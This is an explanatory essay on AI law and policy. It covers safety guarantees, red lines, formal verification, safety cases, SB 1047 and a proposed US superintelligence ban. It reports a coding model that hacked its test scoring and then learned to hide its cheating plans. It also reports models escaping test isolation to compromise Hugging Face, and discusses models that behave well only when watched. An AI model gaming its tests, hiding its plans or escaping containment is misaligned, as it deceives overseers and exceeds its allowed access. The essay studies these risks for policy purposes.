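# Can the law require guarantees of safe behaviour from advanced AI before alignment is solved?

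## What a behavioural guarantee is

A behavioural guarantee is an assurance, with stated strength and assumptions, that an AI system will not take a specified kind of action, such as breaking into computers or helping someone build a biological weapon. A red line is an action that a system must not take, whoever asks for it.

Engineers in some industries routinely give such assurances. AI developers have trouble doing so because no one has solved alignment, the problem of making a system behave as its developers and users intend, including in new situations. People disagree about what the law should require in the meantime for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some want proof of safety before release, and others want a ban until safety can be shown. Others would regulate how developers work, or rely on voluntary measures and on liability after harm.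 Part of the disagreement comes from the word "guarantee", which people use for several different kinds of evidence.

### How developers build a language model

A programmer writes the instructions for a conventional program, so an inspector can in principle find the line that forbids a particular behaviour. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, has no such line. Its developers use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes as learning from data instead of from hand-written instructions. The model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units, store what it has learned, and training adjusts them when the network makes mistakes.

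Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an immense collection of text, mostly to predict the next fragment. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model and may train it to imitate good sample answers. The developer may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters judge the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. In some versions, another AI model does the rating. Developers alternate this training with tests until the results satisfy them.

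Suppose a developer wants its model never to help an intruder. Raters mark down answers that help intruders, and training then makes such answers less probable. This shifts the model's tendencies in situations that resemble the examples, but it does not write a prohibition into the model. Developers have to find out by experiment how far the shift carries into unfamiliar situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can respond inconsistently even to identical inputs, and that current techniques do not reduce failure rates to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

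Developers combine a model with filters, web access and other tools to make a system. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code, to carry out tasks with little supervision. A guarantee can cover the model alone or the whole system. The difference matters because a system with no network connection cannot break into a distant computer, whatever its model's tendencies.

### Two alignment problems

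Developers may state an objective that differs from the one they intend. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on mathematical safety guarantees, points out that a developer has to formalise what counts as solving a problem, and that some gap between the formal version and the intention is hard to avoid. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda drawn up around a conference of more than 100 participants, describes a model that found weaknesses in the way its developer scored its code. The model produced the words "let's hack" and then wrote solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. This training had the same defect as the original scoring, because it rewarded the absence of visible plans to cheat when the developer wanted no cheating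 at all.

The other problem is that a system given a correct objective can still learn a version of it that fails in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still ran skilfully to the end and missed the coin. Reaching the end had earned the same reward as reaching the coin in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two was the goal.

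A raw score can hide this kind of failure. In a later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. The standard agent was mostly running into coins on its way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that after training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level, the agent could find them anywhere. This worked because the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position. Nobody has a complete list of what to vary for a language model that millions of people use for their own purposes.

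A more capable system is not necessarily safer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in a new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. It observes that better planning can reduce incompetence but also make a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In an example the paper describes as speculative, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, may have answered questions about committing crimes because it had learned the wrong goal from acceptable rewards.

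### Four kinds of assurance

Legislators could attach four different demands to a single rule, such as "the system must not break into computers", and each demand would require the developer to provide something different.

The most exacting guarantee is a mathematical proof that the rule holds in every case covered, under stated assumptions. Under the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, the developer would first supply a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a break-in. It might define a break-in as reading from or altering any machine whose owner has not granted access. The developer would also need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how its commands affect other machines. Without a world model, a proof can cover the system's outputs but not their consequences. The developer would then give an auditor a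 proof certificate to check, with a list of assumptions, such as that the register of permitted machines is accurate. The *Singapore Consensus* describes this kind of proof, called formal verification, as a 100% guarantee given its assumptions, but adds that current methods cannot give such strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

The assumptions matter a good deal, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the rule will hold in reality. If the chance of error is 1 in 10,000 per step, a proof covering 1,000 steps justifies about 90% confidence.

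Legislators could also ask directly for an upper bound on a probability, such as no more than one break-in per million tasks. The developer would submit the figure, the degree of confidence in it, the calculation behind it, and the conditions of use to which it applies. The simplest way to get such a bound is to count failures in testing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would need roughly three million clean miles, or three million clean tasks for the rule about break-ins. The test tasks would also have to resemble the tasks that the system meets after release, which is hard to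 arrange when some users are hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and that users got round its precautions within a day of its release.

A regulator might instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer might argue that in tests the model refuses to attack computers, that a filter blocks connections to unlisted machines, and that staff would notice an attempt and stop it. The safety case would contain the test results, the filter's design, records of drills, and answers to a sceptical reader's likely objections. It could also include proofs and probability bounds where the developer has them. A human reviewer then decides whether the whole case is convincing, so the assurance depends on the reviewer's competence and independence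 as well as on the evidence.

Finally, legislators could require careful practices without guaranteeing the result. The developer would hand over policies and records showing how it identified threats, how it tested for hacking ability, when it added safeguards, and how it reports incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, and finds that a small number of regulatory regimes have begun to turn some of these practices into legal duties. Strictly speaking, such a duty provides no behavioural guarantee, because it governs the developer's conduct rather than the system's behaviour. It is also the requirement that developers can most clearly meet today.

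The differences matter in practice once something goes wrong. Suppose the system breaks into a hospital's server a month after release. If the developer had supplied a proof, then the proof contains an error or one of its assumptions was false, and investigators can look for which. If it had supplied a bound of one failure in a million tasks, a single incident would not refute it, because the system may have performed ten million tasks by then. A safety case would have a gap, though the reviewer may have been reasonable in accepting it. A developer required only to follow careful practices may have broken no rule. Legislators who write "must not" without choosing among these leave the choice to regulators and courts.

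### Rules before release and rules after harm

Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which a developer must meet before release, from ex post rules, which impose consequences after a violation or harm. Aircraft manufacturers are subject to both, since they must get a new aircraft type certified before it enters service and can be sued after a crash.

Ignorance about alignment affects prohibitions and ex ante rules differently. A legislature can forbid break-ins absolutely and fine the developer for each one, even if nobody knows how to prevent them all. Criminal law likewise forbids burglary without asking citizens to prove in advance that they won't commit it. An ex ante rule, by contrast, requires evidence of safe behaviour on the day of release. If legislators demand a proof that no developer can produce, they have in effect banned release.

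Ex post rules avoid that difficulty, but they apply only after harm has occurred. Payment cannot repair some harms, and a penalty cannot always prevent them from happening again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once they have released them. A regulator could also combine the two kinds of rule by licensing a system on the strength of a safety case and withdrawing the licence after an incident.

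### Why aircraft and nuclear plants have numerical targets

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that aircraft and nuclear plants must meet exceptionally strict safety standards. They argue that AI systems capable of comparable damage should meet standards at least as strict, and that developers should have to show that their systems do. Their point about the stakes is hard to dispute. Whether regulators could set similar numerical targets for AI developers depends on what the targets for aircraft and nuclear plants are based on.

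In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may occur during the life of every aircraft. A catastrophic failure, one that would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from dividing an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

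Because a billion hours is about 114,000 years, engineers calculate such a failure rate from the aircraft's parts rather than by test-flying one aircraft. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation works because engineers understand the physics of the parts, know the main ways they fail, and have long service records from which to estimate the rates. It also requires the failures to be independent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest similar reasoning for a group of AI models that screen malicious inputs, but one well-made input may fool several models trained on similar data. Multiplying their failure rates would then make the group look much safer than it is.

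Developers of language models have much less to calculate from. No established theory lets them predict from the training data how a model will act in a new setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Developers also replace or modify models so often that any one version rarely builds up a long operating record.

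Even in aviation, the FAA's guidance treats numerical probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement, and the agency does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew error. It also accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex, integrated systems, and it allows manufacturers to rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for setting requirements and checking the design against them, with more rigour where a failure would do more damage. Software is the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model, and its certification relies heavily on careful development practices. People who want to regulate AI developers' practices can therefore cite the aviation precedent too.

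For about two decades, US nuclear regulators imposed demanding rules in advance on a technology whose accident rate they could not calculate, by requiring physical barriers that they could inspect. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Hossein Nourbakhsh's history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954, when there was too little operating experience to estimate the probability of an accident. Regulators instead made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and relied on containment and isolation to protect the public from the consequences. They had no method for quantifying reactor risk until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC worked out explicit goals. In 1983 it set an objective of less than one large-scale core melt per 10,000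 years of reactor operation, and in 1986 it proposed a guideline of less than one large radioactive release per million years. It did not make these goals the sole basis for licensing.

The 1983 goals left out sabotage because, according to the NRC history, the Commission had no basis for measuring that risk. This is a large omission for AI, because some users will search for ways around a system's safeguards, and the programming model in the Singapore example found weaknesses in its own scoring. A numerical target for the rule against breaking into computers would have to cover deliberate attempts by users and by models, as well as failures like a worn valve in a reactor. The reactor targets provide no method for measuring deliberate attempts.

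## The case for requiring proof before release

Some of the best-known researchers in AI want the law to require strong evidence of safety before release, even though nobody can yet calculate a language model's failure rate the way engineers can for an aircraft. They include Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and David Dalrymple, who led the position paper on mathematical guarantees. They think a developer should have to show, with high confidence, that its system will not cross certain red lines, and should not release the system if it cannot.

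Supporters of requiring proof before release want the developer to have to prove that a system is safe, because poorly understood systems will reach the market if a regulator must first prove that they are dangerous. The requirement will keep those systems off the market, including some that would have done no harm. Supporters prefer that mistake to releasing a dangerous system, since a developer can release a delayed system later but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

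Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that testing alone can show that a system is safe. They argue that testers may miss serious failures, and that someone could plant a hidden behaviour that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their point about theory, but engineers also learned from the collapses, an approach nobody wants to take with the most dangerous AI systems.

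### Russell's testimony

In the *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Russell observed that governments require providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches to show that their products meet specified safety criteria before selling them. He thought AI providers should have to do the same, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

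Russell acknowledged that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. Regulators prescribe approved designs for nuclear plants, but they could not do so for AI because the existing methods of making models safer were too unreliable. If those methods were reactors, he wrote, they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

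He therefore suggested some basic requirements, which he called necessary but not sufficient for safety. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers or defamed real people would have to come off the market immediately, and its provider might also be fined. Providers would need a licence and would have to build in a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies.

These requirements are weaker than the principle behind them. Withdrawal from the market applies only after a violation, so a developer could comply with that rule for years without proving anything. Among the rules on the system itself, only the shutdown rule requires a demonstration in advance. Russell expected the threat of withdrawal to work indirectly, by making developers do more research on predictable and controllable systems. A company that could lose its main product would have good reason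 to do that research, but only if it expected someone to notice a violation.

### From Beijing to the United Nations

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and applied the burden of proof to red lines in general. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. It lists rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of suitable evidence. A developer might therefore meet this standard with very good test results, which Dalrymple and colleagues would not accept on their own for the most dangerous systems.

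Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council then drew up some candidates. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes forbidden uses, which bind people, from forbidden behaviours, which a system must avoid even when a user has a legitimate request. An AI agent must not spy through webcams, for example, even if that would help it do its job. The council members listed nine behaviours:

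- copying itself autonomously
- breaking into computer systems
- helping malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction
- physically attacking people, except possibly in authorised military uses that comply with the laws of war
- impersonating a human
- defaming real people
- carrying out unauthorised surveillance
- disclosing private information without authorisation, unless the law requires it
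- discriminating, whether deliberately or not

They stressed that they were not advocating any of the nine as law. A good red line, they thought, should be clear, obviously wrong to cross, and the same everywhere, and they admitted that some of their candidates fall short. Defamation law varies between countries, for instance. (How precisely legislators could define each line is a question in its own right.)

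The council members also wanted red lines that a developer could not satisfy with a simple output filter, because they hoped that the effort of complying would improve safety engineering. This unusual reason for choosing a rule makes the proposal partly a research policy, and by this standard the best red lines are hard to comply with. As evidence of compliance, the council members had in mind a "high-confidence" guarantee like those in aviation and nuclear energy. They called formal proof the gold standard but also mentioned safety cases.

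The campaign reached the United Nations in September 2025, when the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jackson reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (2025) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had all backed earlier open letters about AI risk but did not sign this one at its launch. She noted that this letter, unlike the others, called for binding regulation.

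The signatories wanted red lines to be "clear and verifiable", but their text, unlike Russell's proposal, does not put the burden of proof on developers. The organisers endorsed no particular line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That helped them gather signatures from people who might have disagreed about the details, but it left most of the work to governments.

### What governments did by the deadline

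By late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. On 23 November, with five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Red lines still had support at the UN, whose human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for them in September, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). But most of that autumn's diplomacy concerned testing and disclosure. On 21 September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. Their statement is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan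 Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

Two days later Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, which would be a red line on use. The United States opposed any global regulatory body and wanted governments to build their own expertise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). An international agreement with enforcement would be hard to reach over that objection, since OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their main competitors are American.

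Governments and developers came closest to a joint commitment on 9 November, when they signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) names six states, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to publish the known risks of their systems, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and create ways to interrupt their operation. The last promise resembles the shutdown mechanism Russell proposed in 2023. However, none of the reported promises would require a developer to withhold a system it could not show to be safe. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International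 security of the AI* (2026).

### How Guaranteed Safe AI would work

The diplomats have not had to explain how a developer could produce a high-confidence guarantee, but Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and their co-authors propose a family of methods for doing so, called Guaranteed Safe AI. They add a verifier to the specification and world model described in the previous section. The verifier, usually a program, checks the AI system against both and issues the certificate.

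Suppose a laboratory wants to use AI to design DNA sequences and have them made. DNA synthesis is valuable in medicine, but someone could also use it to obtain the parts of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a screening system to reduce this risk.

The developer first writes a specification under which the system must refuse any sequence whose risk of harmful use is above a set bound, say one in a million, and should accept useful sequences below it. Next the developer needs a world model that describes how molecular structures cause disease. Biologists are unsure about much of this, so the model gives a range of possible risks for each sequence.

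The AI system then proposes a sequence, and the verifier compares the range with the bound. If the risk is between one in a billion and one in ten million, even the highest figure is within the bound, and the verifier certifies the sequence. If the range runs from one in ten million to one in a thousand, the verifier rejects the sequence. It may well be harmless, but the developer has not shown that it is. This expresses the burden of proof mathematically, because any gap in knowledge widens the range and makes approval less likely.

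The verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so nobody has to understand the AI system that proposed the sequence, which may be as opaque as today's language models. An auditor would examine the bound and the world model, both of which outsiders can read and dispute, and then confirm that the certificate follows from them. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. They hope that specialised AI systems, trained only on mathematics and computer science, will do most of the work of finding proofs.

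Certificates of this kind could also help rival countries make agreements, because each could check the other's systems without having to trust it much. The paper notes that several nuclear treaties succeeded largely because the parties could verify what the others were doing.

After release, the developer would have to run monitors that switch to a simpler backup system if they detect signs that the world model is wrong. The developer could also ask for a certificate that expires sooner. In the previous section's example, shortening the certificate's period from 1,000 steps to 100 would raise the justified confidence from about 90% to about 99%.

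Safety is much easier to prove for some applications than for others. The paper's examples of "low-hanging fruit" include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which can be built without a general theory of disease. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it. Whether such a proof is possible is a separate technical question.

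Dalrymple designed a British research programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop these methods. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, launched it in 2024 with £59 million. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would allow a powerful AI system's actions only after verifying them, and to try it in well-defined settings such as managing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have good mathematical models. Success there would be valuable, but it would not show that anyone could write an adequate world model for a general-purpose chatbot.

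### Keeping risk below a threshold

Legislators could place the burden of proof on developers without requiring formal proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that a regulator name the risks that matter and set an acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to present evidence that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 each for a major threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and a widespread loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

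The table gives no period for these probabilities, so a regulator would have to add one. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 per model per year, 50 models that each just met it would together carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per year. A limit for each developer may therefore be too lenient for the whole industry.

The developer could draw its evidence from the model's outputs, internal workings and training. It could also submit evidence about its organisation, such as its protections against theft of the model and its emergency plans. One suggested test checks whether the developer can identify models that behave well only when they detect monitoring. Testers would prepare perhaps 100 models that gave identical outputs on a set of inputs, including an unknown number trained to misbehave when unobserved. The developer would have to pick those out by examining the models' internals. If it failed,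 it would have little basis for claiming that it could detect the same fault in its own product. The paper acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

It is hard to see how a developer could derive a figure like 1 in 100,000 from such evidence. Passing the test with 100 models would be encouraging, but it would not yield a probability of catastrophe. In practice a regulator would have to judge whether the whole argument was convincing enough, as with any safety case, and the threshold would mainly set how convinced the regulator should be. That is still a stronger requirement than the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework says development should stop safely where catastrophic risks are present until developers can manage them, but it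 is voluntary and sets no thresholds.

### SB 1047 in California

In 2024, California's legislators tried to put part of this burden into law with SB 1047, a bill covering the largest and most expensive models. State senator Scott Wiener, who later signed the Global Call, introduced it. The first version required a developer to consider, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon.

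A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to be able to shut the model down and take other precautions. It also could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. So even this version did not require Russell's kind of proof, though it spared developers most of the other duties if they could show that a model was harmless.

The legislators dropped the determination as the bill progressed. A later version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024, after AI companies objected, the legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. This moved the bill from evidence about the model towards evidence about the developer's conduct. Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, under which a court asks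 whether someone behaved as a prudent person would have. A developer might meet it with good records of testing and precautions, even if nobody could say with confidence that the model was safe. The final bill still forbade release where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. Since he complained mainly about which models the bill covered, his veto is weak evidence of whether he would have accepted a stricter burden of proof for the models he thought it should cover. The amendments are more informative, since the companies' objections were enough to weaken the standard before the bill reached him.

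### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that it is unlikely to provide strong guarantees against the main dangers of AI in the physical world. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the dangers people fear most, such as an engineered pandemic, involve living things too complex to model in enough detail. Even a good model would need measurements of its starting conditions, which might be impossible to collect. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that a perfect theory of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is poisonous, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

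They had nonetheless anticipated the general objection, and one of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the certificate guarantees no more than the evidence supports. For people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict, the model could specify a set of things they might do, and the verifier would check that the system is safe whichever of them they do. But certificates may then be too hard to obtain to be useful. In the DNA example, the verifier refused a sequence because the range of possible risks was too wide. With a model of the whole economy, or of everyone who might talk to a chatbot, it could refuse nearly everything.

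Another reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be good at predicting the world, so accurate enough models of it must be possible. This is partly right, but a verifier has to cover every way harm could come about, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. The AI system's knowledge may also lie in billions of weights that no auditor can read.

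Proponents of guarantees based on world models argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. So if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can guarantee it by other means. This is a good reason to prefer their method to relying on tests without examining the assumptions behind them. But it doesn't help a developer whom the law requires to produce a guarantee, and it suggests that a guarantee may not be available for some systems.

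### Would the requirement amount to a ban?

With "so be it", Russell openly accepts that requiring evidence that no developer can supply is, in effect, a ban on release. His supporters can answer that the restriction would end for any developer that produced the evidence, which gives the industry a reason to look for it. A statutory ban, by contrast, might last until legislators chose to lift it.

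Requiring proof could still be very costly, because if a system is safe, every year spent trying to prove it delays some of the benefit. Russell himself estimated the value of general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars, assuming it would raise living standards everywhere to a respectable level. He also sees this value as a reason for urgency about safety, because it attracts investment whether or not anyone knows how to control the AI.

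Even Russell's milder rule, that a system must leave the market if it breaks into other computers, might now remove some of the most capable models if applied strictly. Hindustan Times reports that the 22 leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 said AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A regulator would have to decide whether a break-in during a test counts, and whether a retrained version of the same model may return to the market.

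How close the requirement comes to a ban depends on the red line and the evidence the regulator will accept. If legislators required the maker of a DNA synthesiser to prove that the machine cannot produce certain listed pathogens, the maker would have a realistic chance of complying. They could also require the developer of a language model to submit a safety case about biological weapons, and let a regulator decide whether it was good enough. But nobody can now prove that a general-purpose language model will never help anyone build such a weapon. Requiring that proof would ban these models for now, and legislators would need to defend the law as a ban.

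## The case for prohibition until safety can be shown

Some people want the law to forbid anyone to build at least the most capable systems. They think nobody can adequately guarantee the safety of a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Russell's rule would keep an unproven system off the market, but a ban on development would apply earlier. Its supporters fear that a superintelligence could do irreparable harm while its developer was still training or testing it.

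This fear has some basis in recent events. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applied only once a model was released would not have covered those tests.

### The argument

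The argument for prohibition has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can now give an adequate guarantee that a superintelligence would behave as its developers intend.
2. A superintelligence that behaved otherwise could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, and nobody could undo the harm.
3. No one may impose such a risk on everybody else without strong evidence that it is very small.
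4. Competing developers will not hold back voluntarily for long.
5. Governments should therefore forbid the development of superintelligence until that evidence exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, make the best-known case for the danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI system rather than design it, and that training favours whatever internal goals happen to produce good results, which may be strange. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food that also leads them to enjoy sweeteners containing no energy. They argue that a system with strange goals and superhuman abilities would pursue those goals at humanity's expense, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds one with methods like today's.

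The CoinRun experiments support part of this on a very small scale, since the agent learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. They do not show how likely a far more capable system is to acquire a lethal goal or achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty depends on several such steps that nobody could test safely. But the argument for prohibition requires much less than near-certainty. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and few governments would knowingly let a company take that chance for a product. Opponents need to argue either that the risk is far smaller than this or that a prohibition would not reduce it.

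Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is more pessimistic about a solution. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that there is no evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence, and that the problem may be unsolvable, partly because people cannot fully predict a system more intelligent than they are. On his view, a prohibition would probably have to be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible in principle but would take far more time than the industry is allowing, so a prohibition could end one day.

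### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, all signed it. Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This is consistent with his Senate testimony, which also proposed a restriction that would end once someone produced evidence of safety.

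The two conditions nevertheless require more than proof before release. A developer seeking a licence has to convince a regulator, whereas under the Statement it would have to convince most of the scientific field, which has no procedure for declaring a consensus. Public buy-in concerns consent, so the prohibition could continue even if every expert considered a superintelligence safe. People might still reject it because, for example, they did not want machines to do most of the world's work. As is normal for an open letter, the Statement names no body to decide when either condition has been met, but a legislature would have to appoint one.

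### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the idea into a bill. The Standard reports that Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026 and that Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only matched people across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The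 press release's narrower definition still leaves a court to decide whether "human" means an average person or a leading expert, and how many domains count as "most".

Under this definition the bill forbids a level of capability, so a developer could not defend a superintelligence by showing that it behaves well. This spares regulators the problem of guaranteeing behaviour, but they would still have to recognise the capability in time, and a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it.

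The bill deals with this partly by regulating systems that fall short of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. If that description is accurate, the ban could cover systems well short of superintelligence, since the programming model in the Singapore example had already learned to disguise its plans to cheat.

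The bill also covers "advanced" systems, which The Standard says are generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or basic calculations. Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to do that many. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so this part of the bill covers the kind of model people use today.

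Developers would immediately have to stop training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems, and could not deploy any they had not yet released. Taken literally, the ban would also prevent a developer from retraining a released model to correct a safety fault, unless the law made an exception. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

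These conditions differ a good deal from those in the Statement. The pause could end without any progress in alignment if the department hired its staff quickly and issued weak rules. It could also last for years if a president refused to staff the department. The ban on superintelligence has no end point, so if scientists reached a consensus that it was safe, Congress would have to change the law to allow it.

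*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and that companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as the forced, permanent dissolution of the company.

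Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before its introduction, President Trump had told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law. If they haven't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants Democrats to make a ban and a pause their top priority on the first day.

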